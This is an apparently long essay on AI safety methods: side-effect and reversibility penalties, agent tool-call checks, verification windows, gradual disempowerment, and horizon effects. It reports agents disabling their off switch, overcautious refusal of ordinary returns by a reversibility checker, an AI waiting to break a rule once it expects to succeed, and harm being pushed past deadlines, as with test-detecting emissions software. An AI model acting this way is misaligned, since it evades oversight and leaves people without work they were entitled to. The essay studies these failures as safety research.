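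To calculate the penalty, the agent compares the state it has reached, s, with a baseline state, b, such as the one that would have come about if it had done nothing. R(x; y) measures how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. It is 1 if x and y are the same and 0 if the agent can never get there, and long journeys score less than short ones. The penalty, called relative reachability, is the average loss over all N possible states y:

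(1/N) × Σ max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0)

Suppose the agent could reach all 100 possible arrangements of a room if it did nothing. If we ignore journey times, pushing a box into a corner so that only 60 remain within reach gives a penalty of 0.4. Pushing the box along a wall might leave 95 within reach, which gives a penalty of 0.05.

In one test environment, the shortest route to the goal wedged a box in a corner. Agents with the relative reachability penalty took a slightly longer route that kept the box movable. Agents with a cruder penalty, which measured only how hard it was to return to the baseline, took the shortest route because neither route allowed an exact return and both therefore incurred the maximum penalty.

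Relative reachability compares every pair of states, which would mean a trillion comparisons for a world with a million states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a cheaper method called attainable utility preservation. It measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a handful of other goals. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent could expect for goal i if it takes action a in state s, with later rewards counting for less. The penalty is

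λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing)

where λ sets how cautious the agent should be. For example, suppose the agent could earn 10 for one goal and 20 for another after doing nothing, but 9 and 22 after acting. The changes add up to 3 out of 30, so the penalty is a tenth of λ.

The extra goals can be chosen at random. Breaking a vase makes the agent worse at any goal that involves vases, which may include the one its designers intended. The method counts gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that disables its off switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal. In five small grid worlds, the full method avoided every side effect tested, such as bumping into a person or disabling the switch. The original form of relative reachability succeeded in three of the five.

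Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried the method in a game with billions of states, where patterns of cells grow and die. They used a single extra goal, generated by a neural network from random exploration. In one task the agent caused 39% of an ordinary agent's side effects and earned 11% more reward, but in another it caused about three quarters of them. When the penalty was very heavy, the agent stopped moving.

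The 2020 paper also proves a link between this penalty and reversibility. Suppose the agent is certain to be able to get from either of two states to the other within k steps. For any goal that pays between 0 and 1 per step, the reward it can attain from the two states then differs by at most

(1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the factor by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. With γ at 0.97, the difference is at most 1 if the way back takes one step, about 9 if it takes ten, and 33 however long it takes. An easily reversed action therefore incurs only a small penalty.

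### Checks before an AI agent acts

Language-model agents act through tool calls, which are requests to run a program that might read a file, issue a refund or send an email. Many agents connect to their tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol, which lets a tool's supplier label the tool "read-only" or "destructive". *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) points out that the specification treats these labels as hints.

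Several systems go further and treat a call differently if nobody could reverse it. *CASEL* (2026) gives the example of a web search and a money transfer that are each 20% likely to be mistaken. A check based on uncertainty alone would treat them alike, but *CASEL* scrutinizes the transfer more. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's working context and its environment to an earlier checkpoint, and keeps a record of the failed attempt so the agent can try something else.

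*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) blocks a tool call unless it can find a sequence of further calls that would reverse or nearly reverse the first. It relies on a handwritten list of which tools undo which. In simulated customer service, it raised one small model's average score on airline tasks from 0.35 to 0.46. But scores improved in only eight of 18 combinations of model and task type, and stronger models often did worse. One model's score on retail tasks fell from 0.46 to 0.21, perhaps because the system refused ordinary returns and exchanges.

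Even the airline result may have little to do with reversibility. When Kang and colleagues removed so many entries from the list that the system refused nearly every change, the small model's score rose about as much as it did with the full list. The scores measure whether the agent completed its tasks, which is a poor guide to how much harm the system prevented.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for fully restoring an earlier state: someone must have saved that state in full, the party responsible must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it. They drafted ratings for 536 tools. Of the 203 that change something, they rated 115 irreversible.

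Their experiments also show why undoing an action late is worse than undoing it promptly. An agent edited a file, a colleague then edited it too, and restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work every time. A more careful procedure kept the colleague's changes if they were in a different paragraph, but otherwise had to leave the decision to a person. Over several years, many people may build on an AI's mistake. If an AI drafts a faulty tax rule, a government can repeal it the next day with little disruption, but after five years companies will have built factories because of it.

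Most agents lack even this much protection. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with persistent memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27. Mechanisms for reversing effects outside the agent's own memory and workflow, such as a payment, were rarer still. Some effects have no remedy. *Revisable by Design* (2026) concludes that the only way to make actions easier to undo is to change the tools, for example by redesigning a workflow so that the irreversible steps come last.

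### The economic value of waiting

Postponing an irreversible step has value if people will know more later. Economists call this quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) introduced the idea independently.

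Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would permanently destroy public forests. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government can build such a road now or decide in ten years. Building now brings a net benefit of £2 million over the first ten years. After that, the road is equally likely to turn out to be worth £10 million or, if the lost forest proves precious, minus £8 million.

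| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Build now | 2 + (10 − 8)/2 = £3 million |
| Wait, learn nothing, then build | (10 − 8)/2 = £1 million |
| Wait, learn which case is true, build only if it is the good one | 10/2 = £5 million |

Waiting is the best choice if the government will learn the answer in the meantime. The quasi-option value is £4 million, the difference between waiting with and without that information. A planner who replaced the uncertain future with its average, a gain of £1 million, would build at once. Henry proved that this shortcut leads to irreversible decisions more often than is optimal, even for people who don't mind risk. If people could remove the road and restore the forest for free, building now would be the best choice and would be worth £7 million.

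The argument has limits. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time whether or not anyone developed the land. If the government could learn the road's value only by building it, waiting would be worth just £1 million and building now would be better. People may likewise learn much of what they want to know about an advanced AI only by using it, which favours small trials over waiting. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for caution holds more widely than economists had recognised, but can fail when people are very reluctant to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

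The calculation also required somebody to forecast that the road might turn out to be worth minus £8 million, and that ten years would be long enough to find out. A government that had never considered the forest's value would have put the quasi-option value at zero.

### Which features have to return

No action is strictly reversible. A rover that drives back to its starting point has used power and left tracks, and time has passed. "Reversible" can only mean that certain features return to how they were, and somebody has to choose which ones.

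The choice of features can decide whether a penalty detects a delayed harm. In the earlier example, nobody can remove the foreign fish from the river once they are released. If the state records which species are present, every state without the foreign fish becomes unreachable at the release, so relative reachability penalises it immediately. If the state records only the number of native fish, healthy rivers remain reachable for years, so the penalty is close to zero at first. To choose the right features, the designers would need to know that foreign fish matter, and reversibility was supposed to make that kind of foresight unnecessary.

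Even with computer files, it isn't obvious what must be restored for an action to count as reversed. Waghmare and Sufi tested the standard way to undo a commit in Git, a program that tracks versions of files. It restored the files, but if the user was in the middle of merging two versions, it lost the record of that merge. They left timestamps out of the comparison, which is reasonable, but an auditor might have wanted them. When Sufi used AI assistance to review 148 of the draft ratings of how hard tools are to reverse, only 75 matched, and nearly all the others rated the tool harder to reverse. The disagreements were partly about whether to count people who might have seen the change.

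### Who would undo the action

An action is reversible in practice only if somebody notices the problem and is able and willing to undo the action. The early methods mostly don't address these conditions. In Moldovan and Abbeel's scheme, the recall comes whether or not anything has gone wrong, so nobody has to notice a problem. Relative reachability measures which states the agent itself can reach. If an AI demolishes a dam that only it could rebuild, the penalty may be small because the AI can still reach a state with a dam. But if the AI shuts down at the end of its window, nobody can rebuild the dam for the people downstream.

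When harm is delayed, the people who would have to reverse an action may not be those who approved it. Suppose an AI decides claims for disability benefits, and officials can overrule any decision. Each refusal is reversible in principle but, as with the rover in the gully, it isn't enough that a way back exists. The officials may lose their expertise, like those in the agency described earlier, and a minister who has spent the money saved may not want any refusals reversed.

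### What to compare an action with

Penalties for side effects also need a baseline, and Krakovna and colleagues show that each obvious choice can produce bad behaviour. When the baseline was the agent's starting state, agents in a simulated restaurant took a dish of sushi off the conveyor belt to stop a customer eating it, because eating is irreversible.

Another option is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. In a second test, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. Some agents took the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, because it would have broken without them.

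The third option is to compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. This avoided both problems, but it depends on what happens when the agent does nothing. If an AI is driving on a winding road and does nothing, the car crashes, so spilling coffee in the car would count as harmless by comparison.

Using a society's starting state as the baseline would make an AI resist every irreversible social change, including those that people want. A world in which the AI had never acted is a fairer baseline, but after ten years nobody could say what that world would look like. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment requires less guesswork, but this baseline includes the effects of the AI's earlier actions. For example, it would include any decline in a court system that the AI's decisions last year had set in motion.

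*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation to language-model agents, but its penalty still measures departures from a baseline action that someone must choose, such as deferring to a person.

Doing nothing can be irreversible. In the earlier example of a pathogen leak, waiting a month for better evidence would use up the time in which contact tracing could contain the outbreak. An AI that pauses before every irreversible step would also have to recognise when pausing is irreversible.

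### Whether reversibility needs a long horizon

The grid worlds give direct evidence that reversibility depends on looking far enough ahead. In one, the agent had two steps to disable its off switch before being shut down. An agent using a version of attainable utility preservation that looked only one step ahead disabled the switch. If it did nothing for one step, it could still disable the switch at the next, so acting immediately seemed to change little. The penalty before scaling was 1, but it would have been 250 if disabling the switch had been compared with shutting down. Turner and colleagues fixed this in 2019 by using a perfect model to simulate events up to the ninth time step. An effect that began after that could still go unpenalized.

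Krakovna and colleagues include all later steps in the penalty but give less weight to more distant ones. If the weight falls by 1% a day, a permanent effect that begins in a year counts for less than 3% of one that begins today. A slower decline would raise that share but make the penalty depend more on the model's forecasts for distant years.

A sequence of reversible steps is itself reversible, because people can undo today's step and then yesterday's. But small daily risks compound here as they do for model errors. If each day's step independently has a 99.9% chance of being reversible, the chance of being able to undo a whole year of steps is about 69%. Moldovan and Abbeel avoid this by applying δ to the entire journey home, but then the model has to cover all of it. They mention a version that also requires the agent to return within a fixed time, which would suit a short guarantee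 better. But a rover that could get home today might be unable to next month, after a dust storm.

Some kinds of reversibility need very little forecasting. If an AI edits documents that stay inside one organisation, and the organisation keeps every earlier version, it can restore any of them without having predicted the consequences of the edits. The guarantee lasts only as long as the copies do. If the organisation deletes copies after 30 days, an error discovered on day 31 is permanent, but storage is cheap enough that it could keep them for decades.

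Outside such closed systems, the claim that people could still reverse something in ten years is a prediction about the next ten years. That may be easier than predicting everything that will follow from an action. Penalties for losing options also spare designers from listing which side effects are bad, as their success with random goals shows. But the penalties still require a model of which effects will occur and which will last.

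Requiring reversibility is least useful when the AI's output is information. Waghmare and Sufi class any deliberate disclosure to outsiders as irreversible, because deleting a message doesn't make its readers forget it. By that standard, explaining how to bake a cake is as irreversible as explaining how to make a virus more infectious. An AI that could take only reversible actions could give neither explanation. Somebody has to judge what people might do with each explanation in order to allow the first and refuse the second.

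## Actions that rule out recovery before any harm appears

Some actions can, within hours, remove every chance of recovering from a harm that appears years later. Supporters of short windows can't rely on the next renewal of the guarantee to prevent such a harm, because by then it is certain. But the decisive action happens inside the window, so critics can't say that it lies beyond the verifier's reach.

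Suppose the foreign fish from the earlier example enter the river on a Monday, and the 24-hour window closes on Tuesday. Anglers notice fewer native fish in the fourth year, and the last native fish die in the tenth. A verifier that checks only for harm within the window detects none, because there are as many native fish on Tuesday as on Monday. A recoverability check can detect the coming loss only if the world model includes the fact that the foreign fish breed and displace the natives.

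| The verifier checks | Breeding is missing from the model | Breeding is in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Whether harm occurs within the window | Approves | Approves |
| Whether the river is still recoverable | Approves | Rejects |

The verifier can't supply the missing fact itself, and its approval looks the same whether biologists searched for such mechanisms or nobody did.

Even when a model contains the mechanism, a verifier can reach the wrong conclusion if it uses only the model's average prediction. Suppose the released fish die out 99 times in 100 and otherwise multiply to 50,000. The average is 500, which is within a limit of 1,000. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) defines an irreversible outcome as a set of states that an agent can't leave and that doesn't contain its goal. The paper proves that a planner that uses only the mean predicted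 future can't avoid such an outcome. Dalrymple and colleagues' world models represent the full range of possible outcomes, so a verifier that uses them properly would not make this mistake.

### How far ahead a planner has to look

Researchers who train robots by trial and error have defined this problem formally. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call a state irrecoverable if it isn't yet unsafe but every sequence of actions from it eventually leads to an unsafe state. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) calls a state k-irrecoverable if the system is certain to become unsafe within k steps whatever the controller does. The car that was 30 metres from a wall at 20 metres per second is 2-irrecoverable if each step is a second, and the river on Monday evening is about 3,650-irrecoverable if each step is a day.

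Thomas and colleagues show that an agent with a good enough model can avoid irrecoverable states by looking only a short way ahead. The engineer doesn't have to list those states, only the unsafe ones. But the proof assumes that there is some number of steps, H*, within which harm always follows. The agent loses C points for every step it spends in an unsafe state, and this deters it reliably if

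C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H* − r_max

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest ordinary rewards per step, and γ is again the discount for each step of delay. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.99, the value in their experiments, a penalty of 0.11 is enough if harm follows within ten steps. If harm can take ten years of daily steps, the penalty has to be about 8.5 quadrillion. An agent with that penalty would refuse almost anything that carried the slightest risk of an early accident.

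In one set of experiments, simulated robots that had to run without falling over looked ten time steps ahead and broke the safety rules less often than robots trained by several other methods. Ten steps is a reasonable horizon for this task because a robot that stumbles will fall soon afterward.

### Organisms, information and skills

Living things that reproduce can seem harmless for generations. *The impacts of biological invasions* cites an analysis of 197 introduced plants, which took between 3 and 140 years to become markedly invasive. *Short Lag Times for Invasive Tropical Plants* reports an estimate that woody plants introduced to Europe took far longer to begin spreading, on average 170 years for trees and 131 for shrubs. These figures are rough because they rest on the dates when plants appeared in old planting lists and botanical surveys. The same paper's experimental plantings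 in Hawaii suggest that lags are short for tropical species.

Even when harm appears long after an action, recovery may have been possible at first. A gardener can dig up a dozen escaped shrubs but not a hillside of them, so the point of no return may come decades after planting. With a fast-breeding fish or a contagious microbe, it may come on the first day. A recoverability check must therefore account for how quickly the organism spreads and how quickly people could find and remove it.

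Nobody can withdraw dangerous information once it is published, but the harm may still be avoidable, because an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Suppose an attack depends on three pieces of know-how, and an AI publishes one in each of three windows. A verifier that only checks whether some obstacle remains would block only the third publication, because at least one piece would still be missing after each of the first two. It would also need data on what others had published, since the third piece might already be public.

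A verifier can block a release or a publication because each takes effect at a known moment, but a skill lapses when people stop practising it, so there may be no output to block. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly measured whether clinicians lose skill after working with AI. That study followed 19 experienced doctors performing colonoscopies at four Polish centres. When working without AI, they found adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study had no randomised comparison group, so a change in the patients or the season might explain some or all of the fall.

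Doctors can relearn a skill as long as somebody can still teach it. Recovery becomes much harder once the last good teachers retire, and that date depends on hiring decisions that may have seemed unrelated to the AI.

### Dead ends in intensive care

Researchers can use hospital records to test whether anyone can recognise from data that recovery is no longer possible. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) studied patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They define a dead end as a state from which the patient is certain to die whatever treatments follow, and a rescue state as one from which a good enough choice of treatments is certain to lead to recovery.

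A patient may live for a day or more in a dead end, so looking for imminent death won't reveal it. Fatemi and colleagues instead score each patient's future at −1 if it ends in death and 0 otherwise. Q(s, a) is the best score a patient in state s can expect after treatment a, if doctors choose every later treatment as well as possible. They prove that

−Q(s, a) = P + F + M

where P is the probability that the treatment leads to a dead end, F the probability that the patient dies immediately, and M the probability that the patient dies later through bad luck despite the best care. The total is the lowest probability of death that anyone can still achieve. It equals 1 for every treatment if the patient is already in a dead end. Delay doesn't reduce the score, so a distant death counts as much as an early one, and the method doesn't need an enormous penalty.

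The result also gives a rule that doctors should choose each treatment with a probability no higher than the best chance of survival it leaves. For example, if a treatment leads to a dead end or immediate death at least 80% of the time, doctors should choose it no more than 20% of the time.

Nobody could ethically experiment on patients to estimate these numbers, so Fatemi and colleagues trained neural networks on the records of 19,611 patients, of whom 1,881 had died. The records covered 44 measurements and 25 dose combinations of intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure, in four-hour steps. One network summarised each patient's history. Two others estimated the risk of death and the chance of recovery, so each estimate could be checked against the other. The researchers kept back 2,942 patients for testing, including 282 who died.

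The earliest warnings came 48 hours before death, when the system identified 2.7% of the patients who died as already in a dead end. Twenty-four hours before death, it classified more than 12% of the treatments given to dying patients as harmful. Most deaths came without a long, steady warning, since only 13.9% of the patients who died had a red flag, the system's most serious warning, throughout their last eight hours.

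False alarms were rare (0.2% for the 48-hour warnings), but so were correct alarms. At those rates, the warnings would flag about eight patients who died and five who survived across the whole test group. The five survivors can't have been in a dead end. Fatemi and colleagues set the red-flag threshold at an estimated 25% risk of death, and they warn against treating the flags as exact.

The records also can't prove that a patient who died was beyond saving. They show what happened under the treatments doctors gave, and the networks had to extrapolate to all the others. Fatemi and colleagues counted the last entry in a patient's record as the moment of death, which could be hours or days too early. They also included patients who had asked to stop treatment, so some apparent dead ends may reflect a decision to stop trying. They hadn't tested the system on another hospital's patients or asked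 clinicians to review its advice. A follow-up, *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), gives more weight to the worst likely outcomes and reports earlier warnings, but it also relies on past records.

The networks had about 1,500 deaths to learn from. Historians could offer far fewer cases of a court system that declined beyond repair, and no civilisation has lost control to AI.

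### Gradual disempowerment

Recovery can also become impossible without any single step that a verifier could reject. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could permanently lose control of their future through steady progress in AI, even if no AI tries to seize power. Nora Ammann, who also defends short guarantees, is a co-author.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well largely because they needed people. Firms needed workers, whose wages then paid for what firms sold. Governments needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom could refuse to cooperate. Even a harmful ideology needed living followers, which limited how much it could hurt them. If AI can do all this work better and more cheaply, these pressures weaken. They compare the result to states funded by oil revenue,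 which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

Competition drives the process. A company that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that doesn't, and governments fear falling behind their rivals. Losses in one area then spread to others, for example when companies spend their profits on lobbying. Attempts to fix the problem can also move it elsewhere. If the state supports everyone who has lost their wages, those people rely on a government that no longer needs them.

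All this can happen while every AI follows its own specification. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the process as a build-up of local delegations, many of them rational. A verifier could correctly find each delegation harmless and approve them all.

Tom Davidson doubts that everyone would lose power. In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, he points out that if wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are people, and AIs can invest it for them. He thinks a few people would probably hold most of the power, unless the AIs are misaligned, meaning they don't pursue what their users want. *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, finds no good argument that AIs would collude against people, and expects checks and balances to last. But Kulveit and colleagues don't rely on collusion, because competition alone could push every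 firm and state in the same direction.

Davidson's point about ownership is harder to answer, although owning something doesn't always mean controlling it. Britain's tax authority collects money in the King's name, but he doesn't decide how the government spends it. However, English kings lost that power through a civil war and a revolution, rather than gradually and quietly. If Davidson is right that a small elite would keep control, most people would still have lost the ability to correct that elite's mistakes.

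He also argues that a gradual process leaves time to understand the problem and respond, with AI's help. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the related criticism that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows them down, and leave out the conflict and organised opposition that usually accompany large social changes.

In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, David Duvenaud, another co-author, agreed that AI advisers that are truly on people's side are the biggest reason for hope. But he said that people can see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate, as they have before world wars, and that a government may refuse to let citizens have AIs that would help them organise against it. He thinks the most likely course is a gradual weakening followed by something faster, such as a coup.

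People would probably resist, as Jedlička says, but resistance helps only while it can still succeed. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic means of ever restoring it. They could lose those means before they lose their influence. For example, a government might automate its police so thoroughly that no protest could succeed. If its courts and public services still worked well, a check on how well it treated its citizens would find nothing wrong.

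### A baseline that moves

A regulator might try to control gradual loss by limiting how much each window can reduce the chance of recovery. Suppose the limit is 0.1% of the chance that exists when the window begins. If every window uses its full allowance, the share of the original chance that remains after n windows is

0.999^n

After 1,000 windows, about 37% remains, even though no window broke the rule. With daily windows, that takes less than three years, and less than 3% remains after ten years.

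The rule fails because each window is free to treat the losses of earlier windows as normal. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, as some reversibility measures do, has the same weakness. The repair is to measure every window against one fixed starting point. If q₀ is the chance of recovery at the start and qₜ is the chance at time t, the regulator could require that at all times

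qₜ ≥ 0.99 × q₀

This limits the total reduction across all windows to 1%. If each window cut the chance by 0.1%, the eleventh would break the rule. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) uses a fixed baseline in its model of one person who takes advice from an AI. It compares what the person could originally have achieved alone with what they can expect now, judged by their original goals. A society might reasonably change its goals over 50 years, so it would also need a legitimate way to revise a permanent baseline.

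The fixed budget keeps the losses from all windows within an acceptable total, but it requires far better measurement. To last 1,000 windows, the average loss per window has to stay near 0.001%, and nobody can estimate a society's chance of recovery even to the nearest percentage point. Suppose the chance starts near 100% and estimates can be wrong by five points. If each window cut the chance by 0.1%, the decline would be hidden by the error for about 50 windows, and the total loss by then would be five times the budget.

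A verifier could add up proven limits on the loss in each window instead of measuring the loss. But if it can never prove a limit below 0.01% per window, the budget runs out after 100 windows even if nothing has been lost. A reliable new measurement could restore the unused part of the budget, but then the verifier would need to measure the loss after all.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the share of major company decisions that AIs make, and the complexity of legislation. They acknowledge that there is often no outside reference point for judging how well a society serves its people. These indicators also mostly measure how much influence people have now, and reveal less about whether people could regain lost influence. A regulator who takes the first measurement in 2030 also accepts any earlier loss of influence as part of the baseline.

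The budget also has to cover all AI systems together. If 1,000 systems each cut the chance of recovery by 0.1% in the same window, about 37% of the original chance remains at the end. Somebody would have to divide the budget among the systems, make room for new ones, and stop any that exceed their share.

Dividing it fairly isn't enough, because the effects of separate decisions don't simply add up. Suppose a country has two vaccine factories. One AI approves closing the first because the second can supply everyone, and on the same day another AI approves closing the second because the first can. Each check is correct about the country as it was that morning, but together the two approvals leave it with no factories. A shared register could prevent this by recording which backups each approval relies on, as long as every system uses it.

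Rival companies and countries would have strong reasons to stay out of such a scheme. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more value a limit sacrifices, the greater the incentive to get around it, and that countries that protect human influence could end up poorer and weaker than those that don't. Governments have agreed on shared limits before, as they did for ozone-depleting chemicals, but those limits were easier to measure because the chemicals could be counted in tonnes.

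## Whether a verification deadline moves harm past the deadline

A rule that only limits harm before a deadline also affects which plans an AI chooses. The AI looks for the best plan the verifier will accept, and a plan can pass either because it does no harm or because its harm comes after the deadline. The deadline might therefore cause some of the delayed harm that the verifier misses.

Harm can end up after the deadline in three ways:

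- **Indifference:** the AI's objective ignores everything after the deadline, so the AI neither seeks late harm nor avoids it.
- **Displacement:** causing harm late is the cheapest way to obey a rule against causing it early, so a search for cheap plans finds it.
- **Deliberate waiting:** the AI has a goal that conflicts with the rule, and it complies until it expects that breaking the rule will succeed.

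### The cheapest container that passes

Suppose an AI has to buy a container for toxic waste at the lowest price, and three are on sale.

| Container leaks after | Cost | Passes "no leak within 5 years" | Passes "no leak within 10 years" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 10 | Yes | No |
| 20 years | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| 100 years | 40 | Yes | Yes |

Under the five-year rule, the AI buys the six-year container, which leaks a year after the rule stops applying. If the regulator extends the rule to ten years, the AI buys the 20-year container, and the leak moves from year 6 to year 20. This can happen even if the AI doesn't want a leak or know when one will happen, because durability costs money and the cheapest container that passes tends to only just pass.

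The longer rule still helps. It gives people 14 more years to move the waste, and it solves the problem entirely if the waste becomes harmless after 15 years. Pushing harm past the deadline does the most damage when the danger outlasts the delay and nobody uses the extra time.

One sign that a deadline displaces harm is that the harm moves when the deadline does. If sellers offered containers of every lifetime and charged more for the longer-lasting ones, leaks would cluster just after any deadline the regulator chose. If durability cost nothing and the AI were indifferent to it, leaks would come at many different times, and a later deadline would only prevent the leaks that came before it.

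The regulator could charge for the damage instead of setting a deadline. Suppose a leak does damage worth 50 at any time in the next 99 years. The three containers then cost 60, 70 and 40 in total, so the AI buys the 100-year container. But if the AI discounts future costs by 5% a year, as a business might, damage in year 20 counts for only about 19. The 20-year container then costs about 39 in total and is the cheapest again.

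### Chess programs that postponed a loss

Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, described this problem in chess programs and called it the horizon effect. Programs of the time examined the possible sequences of moves to a fixed depth, then scored the final positions, mainly by counting pieces. A loss just beyond that depth didn't affect the score.

Suppose a chess program looks three moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately, and finds that it is about to lose a trapped bishop. It can first push a pawn, which Black has to answer. The push and the reply use up two of the three moves, so the search no longer reaches the bishop's capture, and the program scores the bishop as saved. On its next turn the threat is still there, and the program may give up a rook for a less valuable piece to postpone the loss again. Some programs did this for five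 or six moves in a row and went from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

The containers only delayed a leak, but the program's delay increased its losses, because it lost the bishop anyway, along with what it had sacrificed to postpone the capture. An AI that props up a failing bank until the end of each window could also make the eventual loss larger.

A fixed horizon can also make a program take a benefit too early. In one chess position, a program could trade an advanced pawn for a knight within its horizon. Two bishop moves would have let the pawn become a queen, but that gain lay beyond the horizon. An AI that manages a forest for one year at a time might cut down young trees because it gets no credit for growth after the deadline.

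The standard remedy is to continue the search past the usual depth until the position is quiet, which usually means that no important captures are pending. This prevents simple mistakes, such as taking a pawn with the queen and overlooking the recapture. It failed in the bishop example because the extended search considered only captures, and Black had to trap the bishop with a quiet move before capturing it. Another remedy was to search two moves further along the program's preferred line, which revealed immediate threats but not slower ones. Nearly 20 years after Berliner's paper, the computer scientist Tony Marsland still called the effect an unresolved defect, in an article that the Chessprogramming wiki quotes.

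A verifier could use the same remedy by checking until an action's effects have settled, instead of stopping after 24 hours. This would work for a drug that the body eliminates in a week and whose effects end with it. But somebody has to decide what counts as settled. For example, a river where a few foreign fish were just released looks settled if only the native fish are counted. Having settled is also a weaker condition than being in a terminal set in control theory, which comes with a proof that some policy can keep the system safe from then on.

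### Deaths after day 30 and exhaust after minute 22

People also work to deadlines, and medicine provides some evidence of the effects. A common measure of surgical quality is the share of patients who die within 30 days. In *Temporal changes in survival after cardiac surgery* (2014), Maxwell, Wong and colleagues found two points at which the pattern of deaths changed. The change around day 6 probably separates routine recoveries from complicated ones. Around day 30, deaths rose abruptly for no clear medical reason. In Medical Xpress (2014), Maxwell suggested that measuring survival at 30 days may lead to more aggressive treatment until that day.

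This evidence is only suggestive. The 95% confidence interval for the later change runs from day 20 to day 35, and Maxwell and colleagues say that further studies are needed to establish a cause. If some hospitals postponed many more deaths than others, measuring deaths over a longer period should change which hospitals look good. Mittel, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Use of 90-day mortality does not change assessment of hospital quality*, found no such change for coronary bypass surgery in New York State. Their result is evidence against large differences in how often hospitals postpone deaths, but it could miss a delay that all hospitals share.

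A deadline can also miss many deaths that nobody has postponed. *Validity and significance of 30‐day mortality rate as a quality indicator* examined seven kinds of cancer operation in Japan. A 30-day period captured only 39% of surgery-related deaths after removal of the oesophagus and 53% after removal of the right side of the colon. Capturing 90% took between 120 and 150 days. A death after the deadline therefore isn't, by itself, evidence that anyone delayed it.

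Diesel cars provide more direct evidence, because investigators could read the software. Fortune (2016), citing a German newspaper, reported that in official tests the exhaust treatment in some Fiat Chrysler models switched off after 22 minutes. The emissions test normally lasts about 20 minutes. Brown reports in *International Team Reveals Mechanisms of VW, Fiat Software Emissions Defeat Codes* that researchers who later examined the engine software found that the Fiat 500X ran its emission controls for the first 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started.

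Fiat Chrysler executive Harald Wester disputed the accusation, telling the European Parliament that the car didn't detect tests and that the software only "modulated" the controls to protect the engine, EUbusiness reported. Italy's transport ministry cleared the company, according to Gardner Web's *German Ministry Claims New Evidence of Fiat Diesel Cheating*. Wester's statement about detection could be true even if the German findings were right, since a car with a simple timer doesn't need to recognise a test.

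Volkswagen's software recognised emissions tests by comparing the car's behaviour with stored test profiles, of which it could hold up to ten, and it turned the emission controls on when one matched. A longer test would catch software that turns the controls off after a fixed time, at least until engineers changed the setting, but it wouldn't catch software that recognises the test however long it lasts. In UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests*, the researcher Levchenko concluded that testing cars on laboratory rollers was no longer enough.

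### What the shutdown timer removes

The shutdown timer mainly guards against an AI deliberately waiting to cause harm. An AI that gains nothing after the timer expires has no reason to wait, unless training has given it a different goal from the one its designers specified.

The timer also leaves the AI indifferent to harm after expiry. If an AI with a one-month objective buys the waste container, a leak in year 6 or year 100 doesn't affect its score, but the price does, because it falls within the month. The timer therefore removes the motive to hold power later, but leaves the incentive to move harm past the deadline as strong as before.

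Operators can give the AI and the verifier different horizons. Suppose the AI's objective ends after a day, while the verifier checks for leaks over ten years. The AI then has little reason to seize lasting power, and it buys the 20-year container because the six-year one would fail the verifier's check. Any protection against late harm comes from the verifier's long horizon, which is the hard part to achieve.

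Designers could instead reward the AI for the condition in which it leaves the world, for example by giving it points for each year of life left in the container. Somebody then has to put a value on every feature that matters later. Such a reward can also bring back the motive the timer removed. An AI that scores well if a river is likely to be healthy in ten years might score highest by taking permanent control of the river on its last day.

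Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher at Berkeley, has designed a stricter version of the time limit, which he described in 2024 on a podcast by the Center for AI Policy. In his Boxed Myopic AI, the system works with one person in a sealed room, and the episode ends when someone presses the button that opens the door. Nothing the AI has told the person can affect the outside world until its reward is final. The AI may be able to predict the effects of its advice on the outside world, but it gets no reward for causing them. Cohen thinks people could build such a system, though the isolation would make it inconvenient for many businesses. The AI also gets no reward for avoiding harm to the outside world, so the person might leave with a plan that works for a year and then fails disastrously.

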